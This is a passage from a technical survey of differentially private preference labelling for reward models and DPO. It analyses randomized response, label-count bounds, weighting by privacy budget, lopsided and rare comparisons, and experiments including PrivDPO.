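where γ is again the smallest slope of σ over the allowed margins. The middle factor is 1/(1 − 2q), so squaring the bound gives the same multiplier as the single pair. As functions of ε, the squared upper bound and the lower bound never differ by more than a factor of five. They do differ, though. At ε = 1, privacy multiplies the upper bound by 4.7 and the lower bound by only 1.3. The bounds therefore establish how the cost grows as ε shrinks, but they can't give a developer an exact number of labels.

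Twice as many features require twice as many labels, with or without flips. The choice of pairs also matters, because the labels provide little information about a feature's weight if two answers to the same prompt almost never differ in that feature. The reward model can still estimate the margins of the compared pairs accurately, since the feature hardly affects them, but it may be wrong about a new pair that does differ in it. To bound the error in the weights themselves, Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan assume that the feature differences vary by at least some minimum amount in every direction. For their one-pass training method, the error bound is inversely proportional to that minimum.

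The factor 1/γ grows exponentially with the range of rewards. It is about 5 if no margin exceeds 1, 22 if margins can reach 3, and 150 if they can reach 5. The upper bound on the number of labels is proportional to the square of this factor, so allowing margins of 3 instead of 1 raises it 19-fold. The bound applies the smallest slope to every pair, so a single pair with a very large margin raises it for the whole dataset. The lower bound does not include this factor, so the two bounds match only if the range of rewards stays fixed. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan leave open whether the dependence on the range can be weaker.

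The analysis also covers annotators who pick the best of K answers. Randomized response reports the true pick with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1) and otherwise reports one of the other answers at random. The privacy factor in the error bound becomes (e^ε + K − 1)/(e^ε − 1), and the number of labels needed grows with its square. At ε = 1, picking from four answers therefore takes about 11 times as many labels as it would without privacy, compared with 4.7 times for pairs.

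### Why another local procedure would not help

The lower bound also covers other ways of protecting the label, such as having the annotator's device add random noise to it and send a decimal number. To prove the bound, Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan construct a large set of possible reward functions, all some distance apart. An accurate estimator must be able to identify which of them produced the data. When ε is small, a private report provides only about (e^ε − 1)² times as much evidence for one reward function over another as the clean label does. The reward functions must therefore be further apart before any method can distinguish them, and this distance sets the minimum error.

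For a label with two possible values, a more direct argument shows that randomized response is the best choice. Take any other procedure, and let a(z) and b(z) be the probabilities that it sends report z when the annotator chose A and when the annotator chose B. Privacy requires that neither probability exceed e^ε times the other. Now define

u(z) = [(1 − q)a(z) − qb(z)]/(1 − 2q)

v(z) = [(1 − q)b(z) − qa(z)]/(1 − 2q).

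Since q/(1 − q) = e^(−ε), the privacy requirement keeps both of these from being negative, and each adds up to 1 over all reports. They are therefore probability distributions. Substituting them back gives

a(z) = (1 − q)u(z) + qv(z)

b(z) = qu(z) + (1 − q)v(z).

A developer who has only flipped labels can draw a report from u for each stored label of A and from v for each stored label of B. These reports have the same distribution as those from the other procedure, so the developer can use the flipped labels to learn anything the other reports would reveal, with the same number of annotators and the same ε.

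### What a trusted holder of clean labels can save

In the central setting, a trusted party holds the clean labels and needs to add much less noise. The central method of Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan adds a single random term to the total loss before minimizing it. The size of this term depends on how much one label could change the result, which doesn't grow with the number of labels, n. The rest of the loss does grow with n, so the error from privacy falls as 1/(εn). Flipping adds separate noise to every label, and for small ε the combined error falls only as 1/(ε√n).

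For example, suppose 10,000 annotators compare an evenly matched pair. A trusted holder could compute A's share of the clean labels and publish it with a little noise. One label can change the share by at most 1/n, so noise from a Laplace distribution (a two-sided exponential) with scale 1/(εn) is enough for ε-differential privacy. The standard errors of the published share, in percentage points, are:

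| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, no privacy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Clean labels, noise added to the share | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Flipped labels, corrected | 1.08 | 10.0 |

At ε = 0.1, central privacy adds almost no error here, while the flipping used for local privacy makes the error twenty times as large. As more labels are collected, the error added by central privacy shrinks further relative to ordinary sampling error, but flipping always requires 400 times as many labels to reach the same error as training without privacy.

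Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan compared the local and central settings in simulations with five features, between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons, and ε between 0.1 and 1. Errors were largest with flipped labels, smaller with the central method, and smallest without privacy. How much error privacy adds is less certain in the central setting than in the local one, because their upper and lower bounds for the central setting differ by a factor of about d.

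This saving requires annotators to hand over their true choices and trust whoever receives them to add the noise, store the choices safely and not use them for anything else.

Access to clean labels doesn't automatically reduce the number of labels needed. PrivDPO, Jiang and colleagues' method, uses clean labels but makes the same random updates as the unbiased loss does on flipped ones. In a single pass over the data, it therefore needs as many labels as the local approach, while also requiring a central party trusted with the clean labels. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless report results comparable to ordinary DPO on several benchmarks.

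### From reward error to policy

Errors in the reward matter mainly because they make the trained policy worse. For robust DPO, the unbiased loss applied to DPO, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan bound how far the policy's average true reward can fall short of that of the intended policy. If the log-probabilities are linear in d features, apart from normalization, the shortfall is at most of order

√κ/(γβ(1 − 2q)) · √(d/n).

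The number κ measures how well the starting model covers the features. It is the largest variation in features under any allowed policy, divided by the smallest variation under the starting model. Solving for n shows that keeping the shortfall below a fixed size takes 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many labels as with clean data, the same factor as before.

This form of the bound holds only if the sampled comparisons vary in every direction of the feature space. Otherwise their proof adds a regularization term, which contributes an error that falls only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many labels instead of four. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) proves a rate of n^(−1/2) instead. It reduces both reward modelling and DPO to estimating the weights of a logistic regression. In its analysis of reward models, the regularization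 can shrink roughly as d/n, whereas the earlier proof needs it to be at least of order √(d/n). The slower rate therefore came from the earlier proof rather than from the flipped labels.

*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* proves a still faster rate, with a shortfall of order 1/((e^ε − 1)²n) for ε up to 1. The rate is faster because of how the paper measures the shortfall, not because of its training method. It uses the objective that RLHF maximizes, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, whereas the earlier bounds count only the average reward.

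Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the true margin is 1, and β = 1. The best policy gives the better answer 73.1% of the time. If the reward model learns a margin of 0.9, the trained policy gives it 71.1% of the time, and the average reward falls by 0.020. But the policy also stays closer to the starting model, which reduces the drift penalty by 0.019, so the full objective falls by only 0.001. If the learned margin is 0.8, the average reward falls by 0.041, twice as much, and the full objective falls by 0.004, four times as much.

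In general, the shortfall in the full objective is β times the KL divergence of the trained policy from the best one. For small errors, this is about the variance of the reward error over the policy's answers, divided by 2β. The objective is smooth and reaches its maximum at the best policy, so a small change from that policy lowers it very little. The squared reward error falls as 1/((1 − 2q)²n), so the shortfall does too. The best policy does not maximize the average reward alone, so the average reward changes in proportion to the error itself.

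Halving the shortfall takes twice as many labels when it is measured by the full objective and four times as many when it is measured by average reward. Under either measure, flipping labels with probability q multiplies the number of labels needed by about 1/(1 − 2q)², because both bounds depend on q and the number of labels n only through the effective sample size.

The paper also proves a lower bound that matches the faster rate once there are enough labels. With few labels, it follows the slower rate because the errors are too large for the quadratic approximation to hold. Both bounds also depend on coverage. If the best policy often gives answers that the starting model rarely produces, the comparisons contain little evidence about them. To account for this, the proposed method subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated reward, so that the policy doesn't favor an answer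 just because its reward was overestimated. At a fixed confidence level, the allowance grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2q).

A trusted holder can save labels here too. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* proves a central bound on the same kind of shortfall. For a fixed β, and apart from logarithms, it is of order

d/n + d/(n²ε²).

The privacy requirement adds the second term, which is smaller than the first once n exceeds about 1/ε². At ε = 0.1 that is about 100 comparisons, although the hidden constants could raise this number considerably.

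### Annotators with different flip probabilities

When annotators choose their own privacy budgets, a stored label from someone with ε = 2 contains much more information than one from someone with ε = 0.5, and the training should take this into account. Xu, Sun and Cheng first apply Warner's correction to each label separately. If y is 1 when the stored label names A and 0 when it names B, the corrected value is (y − q)/(1 − 2q), with that annotator's own q. On average it equals the original win rate p, and its variance is

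¼[1/(1 − 2q)² − (2p − 1)²].

The most accurate weighted average weights each value in inverse proportion to its variance. Since p is unknown, Xu and colleagues drop the second term of the variance, which leaves a weight proportional to (1 − 2q)². The dropped term is usually small. At ε = 1 and p = 0.75, for example, the first term is about 19 times as large.

Suppose an evenly matched pair has 1,000 labels, half from annotators with ε = 2 and half from annotators with ε = 0.5. The effective number of clean labels depends on how the developer combines them:

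| Method | Equivalent clean labels |
|---|---|
| Correct each label and weight by (1 − 2q)² | 320 |
| Use only the labels with ε = 2 | 290 |
| Correct each label and weight all equally | 109 |

Equal weighting is worse than discarding half of the data, because the correction magnifies the noisiest labels most and they then dominate the average. The unbiased loss has the same problem, since its extra push of q/(1 − 2q) is largest for the annotators who flip most, so a developer who uses it with mixed budgets should add the weights. The noise-aware likelihood doesn't need them if it uses each annotator's own q. At a margin of zero, its push for a label is (1 − 2q)/2, the same as that of the weighted unbiased loss up to a common factor.

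The weights are harmless only if all annotators share the same win probabilities, as Xu and colleagues assume. In the example, the cautious half of the annotators receives 9% of the total weight. If people with an unpopular opinion are more likely to ask for strong privacy, the weighted reward model will mostly reflect everyone else's preferences. Equal weights would avoid this bias but make the estimate much noisier.

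### Recovering the top answers or the full ranking

Xu and colleagues also work out how accurately their method scores and ranks a fixed set of items. Let s be the number of comparisons each item appears in, and Q the average of (1 − 2q)² over the annotators, where q is each annotator's flip probability. The largest error in any item's score is at most of order 1/√(sQ), up to a logarithmic factor, and they prove that no method using the same private comparisons can improve on this order. If all annotators share one flip probability, 1/Q is the usual multiplier 1/(1 − 2q)². When privacy budgets differ, a minority of annotators with weak privacy can supply most of the information.

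The result also limits how much a larger dataset can strengthen privacy. For small ε, Q is about ε²/4, so annotators can halve ε without losing accuracy if there are four times as many comparisons per item. If ε shrinks at least as fast as 1/√s, the estimated scores never converge to the true ones. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, errors grew with the number of annotators when ε shrank slightly faster than 1/√s, and fell when it shrank slightly more slowly.

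Recovering the order is easier. To pick the best K items, the method only has to separate the item in place K from the next one down. If Δ is the difference between their true scores, the expected share of wrong items in the top K falls at least as fast as

exp(−C·s·Q·Δ²),

where C is a constant that depends on how margins turn into choices. If this expression is 10% for some number of comparisons, doubling the number reduces it to 1%. The error in the scores shrinks only by a factor of about 1.4. In one simulation, 300 annotators with budgets between 1 and 5 each compared about half of all pairs among 30 items, whose true scores were 0.15 apart. The method identified the top 15 without error, averaged over 200 runs.

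For the full ranking, the bound averages the same expression over every pair of neighbours in the true order, so the smallest gaps contribute most of the mistakes. Halving the gap between neighbours quadruples the number of comparisons needed, and flipping labels multiplies that number by 1/Q, which is 4.7 if everyone uses ε = 1.

Xu and colleagues tested the ranking on real choices by 60 people among ten types of car. Three methods produced the same ranking from the original labels, and the researchers used that ranking as the reference. They then randomized the labels 200 times with varying budgets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average ranking error was 0.076 for their weighted correction and 0.084 for an uncorrected Bradley–Terry fit to the flipped labels. It was 0.120 when they protected the labels with Laplace noise instead of flips, which fits the argument that other local procedures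 can't do better. The small advantage over the uncorrected fit probably comes mostly from the weights, because uncorrected training keeps the order when annotators compare every pair equally often, and the survey covered all 45 pairs of cars.

These ranking results depend on many comparisons of the same items. A typical preference dataset has one label per pair, so s is 1, and the bounds for linear rewards are the better guide to how many labels a reward model needs.

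## Close, lopsided and rare comparisons

An evenly matched pair needs 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many labels with flips as without. This multiplier can be far larger for other pairs, and it depends on whether a developer wants to know which answer is better or by how much. All figures in this section use q = 0.25 (ε = 1.1), where the multiplier for an evenly matched pair is four.

### Close comparisons

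Suppose annotators prefer A to B 55% of the time, which is a margin of 0.20, and the developer picks whichever answer has more wins. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value, caps the chance of picking the wrong answer after n labels at

exp(−2n·g²),

where g is the distance between the win rate and one half. With clean labels g is 0.05, and the cap falls to 5% at about 600 labels. Flipping moves the win rate to 52.5% and halves g, so the developer needs about 2,400. The inequality is cautious, and a normal approximation gives about 270 and 1,080, but the ratio is still four. A 51–49 pair needs 25 times as many labels in either case.

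The flips increase random error but add no bias towards the wrong answer. A still wins more than half of the stored comparisons, so more labels always help. With 600 labels, the flips raise the chance of picking the wrong answer from 0.7% to 11%. With a single label, they raise it only from 45% to 47.5%. The flips therefore mainly harm pairs that had just enough labels to identify the better answer. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, ranking errors on flipped labels fell steadily as the gap between neighbouring items widened from 0.05 to 0.15.

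Mistakes about close pairs also lose little reward. The expected loss from picking the apparent winner is the margin times the chance of being wrong. That product is small when the margin is tiny, and also when it is large, because mistakes are then unlikely. With 100 labels on a pair, it never exceeds about 0.03 units of reward on clean labels or 0.07 on flipped ones. The loss can be larger when a developer picks the best of many answers, because the model has often overestimated the reward of the top-scoring answer.

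An experiment by Wu shows how much training depends on close pairs. Wu reversed the labels of 30% of the training pairs, choosing the pairs with the smallest margins, those with the largest, or a random set. Reversing the small-margin pairs made the smaller of Wu's two networks order 40% of test pairs differently from a network trained on the original labels, compared with 23% for the large-margin pairs and 20% for the random set. The experiment doesn't measure how badly random flips hurt close pairs, because reversing every label in a group teaches the network the opposite preference for that group, while randomized response leaves about three-quarters of the labels in every group intact.

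### Lopsided comparisons

When one answer nearly always wins, the winner is easy to identify even after some labels are flipped. With 13 labels, the majority picks the better answer of a 95–5 pair with less than 5% error, and 11 labels are enough for a 99–1 pair. The size of the margin is harder to estimate.

Fisher information measures how much one label reveals about the margin m. If the label names A with probability P, the information is the squared slope of P with respect to m, divided by P(1 − P). With many labels, the variance of the best estimate is one over the total information. For a clean label, P = p = σ(m) and the slope is p(1 − p), so the information is

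p(1 − p).

For a flipped label, P = p̃ = q + (1 − 2q)p. The slope shrinks by 1 − 2q, and the information is

(1 − 2q)²[p(1 − p)]²/[p̃(1 − p̃)].

Dividing the second expression by the first gives the share of the information that survives flipping:

(1 − 2q)²p(1 − p)/[p̃(1 − p̃)].

Dividing one by this share gives the number of flipped labels needed to replace one clean label. The table also shows how many labels it takes to estimate the margin with a standard error of 0.5.

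| True win probability | True margin | Clean labels | Flipped labels | Flipped per clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16 | 64 | 4 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 21 | 107 | 5 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 44 | 415 | 9 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 84 | 1,414 | 17 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 404 | 31,000 | 77 |

When one answer is much better than the other, the estimated margin between them depends on the worse answer's rare wins, and flipping labels makes these hard to distinguish from false ones. In 1,000 clean comparisons of a 99–1 pair, the worse answer wins about ten. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, it appears to win about 255, but only about eight of those wins are real and the other 247 or so are reversed votes for the better answer.

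Xu and colleagues' formula for the variance of a corrected label gives the same multipliers. As p rises from 50% to 95%, the variance of a clean label falls from 0.25 to 0.05, because annotators agree more. The variance of a corrected label falls only from 1 to 0.80, because most of it comes from the flips.

For large margins, each further unit multiplies the number of clean labels needed by about e, or 2.7, and the number of flipped labels needed by about e², or 7.4. Chowdhury and colleagues left open whether the number of labels has to grow with the range of rewards as fast as in their bound, by a factor of about e² per unit. With clean labels, slower growth may be possible. But if a dataset consists mostly of pairs near the largest margin, the information in flipped labels does shrink by a factor of about e² per unit, and no choice of loss can restore it.

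Correcting for the flips therefore replaces a bias with a variance. The next table compares the two for pairs with 1,000 flipped labels each.

| True win probability | True margin | Uncorrected margin, on average | Its standard error | Standard error of the corrected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.07 | 0.07 | 2.8 |

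On the close pair, the correction gains almost nothing at this sample size because the bias it removes is about as large as the variance it adds. It clearly helps on the 95–5 pair. On the 99–1 pair, the uncorrected estimate is precise but wrong. The corrected estimate would eventually converge to the true value, but with 1,000 labels there is a 37% chance that the better answer wins at least three-quarters of them, which makes the corrected margin infinite. With 10,000 labels, the chance is still 13%.

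This matters if the worse answer is dangerous. With 1,000 flipped labels, the standard error of the original win rate is 2.8 percentage points, so the developer can't reliably tell whether annotators would choose the dangerous answer one time in 100 or one time in 20. It would be just as uncertain how often a policy trained with β = 1 would give that answer.

Accuracy tests will not reveal the problem, because they check only which response gets the higher score. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an experiment with reward models trained on graded ratings, some of which were shifted or replaced at random. Accuracy on safety comparisons stayed between 74% and 90% in every setting except fully random labels, while random ratings lowered accuracy more on hard chat and reasoning questions. The paper attributes this difference to safety preferences being clearer. That fits the calculation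 above, but the experiment did not use symmetric flips, and accuracy does not measure the margins.

Even ordinary reward models can rank answers well but give inaccurate probabilities. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested models from a public benchmark, comparing the predicted probability that an answer was the best of four with how often it actually was. Models with more accurate probabilities tended to score higher on the benchmark, but not always. The relationship was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with exact constraints, where a small error can make an answer worthless.

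### How the corrected losses weight lopsided pairs

If a pair has enough labels of its own, the noise-aware likelihood and the unbiased loss give the same margin, because both match Warner's estimate of the win rate. They differ when one set of weights has to fit many pairs at once. For any label, the push of the noise-aware likelihood equals the push of the unbiased loss multiplied by

(1 − 2q)²p(1 − p)/[p̃(1 − p̃)],

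with p and p̃ computed from the model's current margin. This is the share of information that survives flipping. Relative to the unbiased loss, the noise-aware likelihood gives a label a weight of 1/4 if the model considers the pair even and 1/77 if it predicts a 99% win.

The unbiased loss has no such discount, and the noise in its push is equally large at every margin. PrivDPO makes the same updates, so it has the same weakness. Jiang and colleagues designed it to preserve the strength of the ordinary DPO push, which is small when the model already fits a label well. When the model puts the chosen answer ahead by 4, that push is 0.018, while the noise that PrivDPO adds has a standard deviation of 0.87. The push is right on average, but a single update on such a pair is almost entirely noise.

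A small example shows the cost. Suppose the reward is one feature times one weight, and the true weight is 1. In half of the comparisons the answers differ by 1 in this feature, and in the other half by 4, so the true margins are 1 and 4. For large samples, these are the numbers of labels that estimate the weight with a standard error of 0.1:

| Labels and loss | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 420 |
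| Flipped labels, noise-aware likelihood | 4,200 |
| Flipped labels, unbiased loss on the margin-1 half only | 4,900 |
| Flipped labels, unbiased loss | 11,500 |

The third row counts the discarded labels too. A developer who uses the unbiased loss would do better to discard the lopsided half of the data than to train on it. That half provides 59% of the information about the weight in clean data and 14% after flipping. The noise-aware likelihood can use that remaining information without the noise dominating.

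The noise-aware likelihood generally has this advantage when the Bradley–Terry model is correct and there are enough labels, because it is the maximum-likelihood method for flipped labels and so reaches the limit set by Fisher information. The unbiased loss is convex, but convexity doesn't make it use labels efficiently. It does keep its own advantage when preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model.

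### Rare comparisons

If a pair has one label, there is a 25% chance that the label is reversed. With three labels, there is a 16% chance that at least two are reversed. The table combines these reversals with disagreement among annotators to give the chance that the labels favour the worse answer.

| True win probability | One clean label | One flipped label | Majority of three clean labels | Majority of three flipped labels |
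|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 47.5% | 43% | 46% |
| 95% | 5% | 27.5% | 0.7% | 19% |
| 99% | 1% | 25.5% | 0.03% | 16% |

Flipping labels harms rare comparisons most when they are lopsided. One or two annotators are enough to settle an obvious case when labels aren't flipped, but with flips, even three labels give the wrong preference about one time in six.

Correcting the win rate does not help with so few labels. If A wins all four comparisons, Warner's formula gives (1 − 0.25)/0.5 = 1.5, an estimated win rate of 150%. Three wins give 100%, two give 50%, one gives 0% and none gives −50%. Under either corrected loss, only an even split leads to a finite margin.

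Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, studied the same difficulty in classification networks that memorize their training labels. Liu treats the unbiased loss as training on a corrected label, capped at 0 and 1, and asks when this works better than reproducing the noisy labels. The correction almost always helps when an example appears many times. At q = 0.25, Liu's theorem guarantees a 95% probability that it helps once the example has 24 labels. But the correction can push the model further towards the wrong class if the example appears only a few times.

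An example with three labels and no doubt about its true class shows how. If one label is flipped, which has a probability of 42%, the correction cuts the share of wrong predictions from 33% to 17%. If two are flipped, which has a probability of 14%, it raises the share from 67% to 83%. Liu's general formula puts the chance of harm at no less than 27%, which is too high for this case, but the qualitative point holds. When an example has only one label, the capped correction changes nothing. Liu considers label smoothing safer there because it limits the model's confidence, although it still ranks the two classes as the label does.

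Reward models can overfit to rare comparisons even without deliberate flips. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three answers, whose true rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B and C. Annotators compare A with B 1,000 times and A with C once. C wins its only comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, minimizing the ordinary loss places C infinitely far above A, so picking the top answer returns C because of a single label. Flipping raises the probability of this outcome to 0.38.

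They also prove that such failures don't disappear as the dataset grows. If each comparison has a 1/n chance of being the A–C pair, a dataset of n comparisons contains exactly one of them about 37% of the time. Multiplying by 0.27 gives a 10% chance that C ranks first for this reason, however large n is. With flips, the chance is 14%.

Stopping early avoids this particular error. Zhu and colleagues show that after one gradient step from equal scores, each answer's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example with flipped labels, A has about 231 more wins than losses, while C's single label gives it one more or one fewer, so A stays ahead either way. But stopping early also introduces a bias that depends on how often each answer is compared. B has about 231 more losses than wins, so it scores far below C, although the two are equally good.

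After each pass over the data, their own method moves every label part of the way towards the model's current prediction. On frequent pairs, the scores fit the data before the labels have moved much. On rare pairs, the labels drift to one half before the scores have moved, so a rarely compared answer stays close to its starting score. The method has to stop in time, because a pair's score and label both stop changing only at a tie.

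Zhu and colleagues tested this on reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters. A larger reward model supplied the labels, drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes, while the new method's test loss kept falling. The experiments did not include deliberately flipped labels. On flipped labels, the method would fit frequent pairs to their stored win rates, so their margins would still be too small unless the loss also used q. For rare pairs, the method reduces a large variance but adds a bias towards a tie, which is sensible for a matter of taste but less so if one answer is dangerous.

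### When rare cases can borrow from common ones

A reward model can also learn about a rare prompt from labels on other prompts. Suppose a prompt about an unusual disease has one label, and its two answers differ mainly in whether they advise seeing a doctor. If the answers in 1,000 close comparisons on other prompts differ in the same way, the model can estimate the value of that advice from their flipped labels with a standard error of 0.13. Reversing the rare prompt's own label would then change the estimate by only about 0.008.

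A borrowed feature helps only if it tracks answer quality. Wu found that uncorrected reward models relied more on length as more labels were randomly flipped. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with no flips to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. Such a model may prefer the longer answer to a rare prompt even if the shorter one is better.

The model can't borrow from other comparisons if the feature that decides a comparison appears nowhere else. For example, suppose a question asks about mixing two uncommon chemicals, and one answer omits that the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Labels on other prompts can teach the model that people dislike dangerous advice, but not that this answer is dangerous, unless the network already represents that fact from its earlier training. If only one comparison in 1,000 involves such a feature, the dataset must be about 1,000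 times as large as one in which every comparison does for the same guarantee under Chowdhury and colleagues' bound for the fully trained unbiased loss.

Collecting labels for the rare prompt itself requires far fewer of them. If 95% of people would prefer the safe answer, 13 annotators can identify it with less than a 5% chance of error, although estimating the margin to within 0.5 would take about 1,400. Each label has to come from a different person, to protect each person's privacy budget. Because the prompts and answers stay readable, a developer can look for unusual prompts and request these extra labels without seeing anyone's true choice.

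## What experiments with known flip probabilities found

Measuring how well training recovers true margins requires knowing the true reward, which usually means running a simulation. In their 2023 simulations comparing local with central privacy, Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan also tested the unbiased loss. They drew the true weights and the answers' features from Gaussian distributions, with 3, 5 or 10 features, and repeated the experiment 100 times at each sample size. Even with 10,000 comparisons, the weights learned from flipped labels were further from the true weights than those learned from clean labels.

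Some of that gap comes from lost information, since 10,000 comparisons at ε = 0.1 carry only about as much information as 25 clean ones. Some may also come from unfinished training. The update leaves out the division by 1 − 2q, and the simulations used the same untuned learning rate for clean and flipped labels, so at ε = 0.1 the average step on flipped labels is only a twentieth as long as on clean ones. The simulations didn't include an uncorrected model trained on flipped labels, so they don't show how much the correction helps.

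### The film-review test

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan made that comparison on text in 2024. They had GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, complete the openings of film reviews, and used a sentiment classifier's score as the true reward. Before flipping, the label always favored the more positive of the two reviews. They removed pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 or less, flipped labels with q = 0.4, and trained on 10,000 of the remaining pairs.

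They trained some language models with DPO. For others, they first trained a separate reward model and then trained the language model against it with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table gives the average true reward of the reviews the models wrote.

| Labels and loss | Reward model, then PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Flipped labels, ordinary loss | 0.78 | 0.88 |
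| Flipped labels, label smoothing | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Flipped labels, unbiased loss | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The reported standard deviations are almost exactly what they would be if every review scored either 0 or 1. An average of 0.78 therefore means that roughly 22% of the reviews were negative, compared with 6% for the unbiased loss.

At q = 0.4, uncorrected training on a single pair can't learn a margin above 0.41, so a fixed penalty for drifting from the starting model has more influence than the developer intended. This can't be the whole explanation, because smoothing lowers the cap to 0.08 and the smoothed reward model still led to better reviews than the uncorrected one. Smoothing may have limited memorization, or the difference may be chance. The uncorrected DPO model scored 0.93 after 200 training steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 600, so gaps of this size can appear within one run.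 The DPO model with the unbiased loss scored 0.99 at every checkpoint.

This was an easy test. There were no near-ties and the scores were close to 0 or 1, so most pairs probably compared a clearly positive review with a clearly negative one. The original labels also contained no disagreement, so there were no finite Bradley–Terry margins to recover. The results show that the correction can restore a policy's performance at a high flip rate, but not that it recovers the reward values.

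### PrivDPO and the unbiased loss

The largest experiments are from PrivDPO, which Jiang and colleagues published in August 2026. PrivDPO multiplies the DPO loss of each clean comparison by a random number. A short calculation shows that this gives the same updates as the unbiased loss on flipped labels.

Let h be the model's margin in favour of the answer that the annotator chose, and let ψ = σ(−h) be the ordinary push. Write ∇h for the gradient of this margin with respect to the network's weights. The gradient of the ordinary loss is

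−ψ∇h.

If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the gradient would be −(ψ − 1)∇h. The choice therefore affects only the number in front of ∇h, and this is the number that PrivDPO randomizes. It multiplies the loss by

w = 1 + 1/[ψ(e^ε − 1)], with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1),

w = 1 − [1 + 1/(e^ε − 1)]/ψ, otherwise.

The gradient becomes −wψ∇h, so ψ is replaced by one of two values:

ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1) or ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1).

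On flipped labels, the unbiased loss adds its constant push of 1/(e^ε − 1) to the ordinary push towards the reported winner. For an unreversed label, this gives ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1). For a reversed label, the ordinary push is 1 − ψ towards the other answer, so the push towards the chosen answer is

−(1 − ψ) − 1/(e^ε − 1) = ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1).

A label stays unflipped with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), so both values and their probabilities are the same as in PrivDPO. For example, at ε = 1, if the model rates the two answers equally, both methods push the chosen answer up by 1.08 with probability 73% and down by 1.08 with probability 27%. The average push is 0.5 upward, the same as the ordinary push on a clean label.

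The two methods match on each random draw, as well as on average. With the same starting model, comparison order and random draws, they produce the same final model after a single pass. Jiang and colleagues' results therefore also apply to the unbiased loss on flipped labels, though they never trained it under that name.

Their criticism that randomized response biases DPO therefore applies only to uncorrected training. They also write that simple post-processing of the flipped preferences isn't enough to remove the bias, but changing the loss is. The calculation doesn't depend on how the model computes h, so it also holds for an explicit reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

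### What PrivDPO recovered

Jiang and colleagues trained three language models for one pass over each of three datasets. The table shows their results for HH-RLHF. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model's implicit reward was higher for the answer that the original label favours. The margin is the average of that answer's implicit reward minus the other's. "Uncorrected" means training on flipped labels with the ordinary DPO loss.

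| Model | ε | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, PrivDPO | Accuracy, no privacy | Margin, uncorrected | Margin, PrivDPO | Margin, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.5 | 54.6% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 0.026 | 0.108 | 0.309 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1 | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.5% | 0.063 | 0.156 | 0.309 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5 | 58.6% | 59.4% | 64.8% | 0.040 | 0.154 | 0.393 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1 | 60.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% | 0.109 | 0.316 | 0.393 |
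| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5 | 59.0% | 61.1% | 66.2% | 0.045 | 0.186 | 0.487 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 62.7% | 64.9% | 66.2% | 0.143 | 0.359 | 0.487 |

The other two datasets were UltraFeedback and TL;DR, a collection of paired summaries of Reddit posts. Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, uncorrected training at ε = 1 lost an average of 2.6 percentage points of accuracy compared with training without privacy, and PrivDPO lost 1.2. At ε = 0.5, the losses were 5.6 and 3.6 points.

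The margins differed much more. The formula for a single pair predicts that uncorrected training multiplies small margins by 1 − 2q, which is 0.245 at ε = 0.5 and 0.462 at ε = 1, and shrinks large ones further. Real language models showed about this much shrinkage. Over the nine combinations, the uncorrected margin averaged 0.24 times the PrivDPO margin at ε = 0.5 and 0.40 times at ε = 1.

Larger training steps could produce a similar ratio, because while all margins are close to zero, the unbiased push is the ordinary push divided by 1 − 2q. However, Jiang and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor. This makes step size a less likely explanation. Running the uncorrected loss with a higher learning rate would test it.

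PrivDPO's margins were still smaller than those from non-private training, averaging 57% of their size at ε = 0.5 and 76% at ε = 1. An unbiased loss doesn't recover the information that flipping destroys. The roughly 161,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF carry as much information as about 9,700 clean ones at ε = 0.5 and 34,000 at ε = 1. The extra noise also enlarges the gradients, so AdamW takes smaller steps in the direction that the labels agree on.

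The private and non-private runs also started from different models. Developers usually fine-tune a model on the chosen answers before DPO, but this would reveal the annotators' choices, so Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned on both answers equally for the private runs. The run without privacy used the usual method. The gap between PrivDPO and ordinary DPO therefore includes the effect of this difference in fine-tuning.

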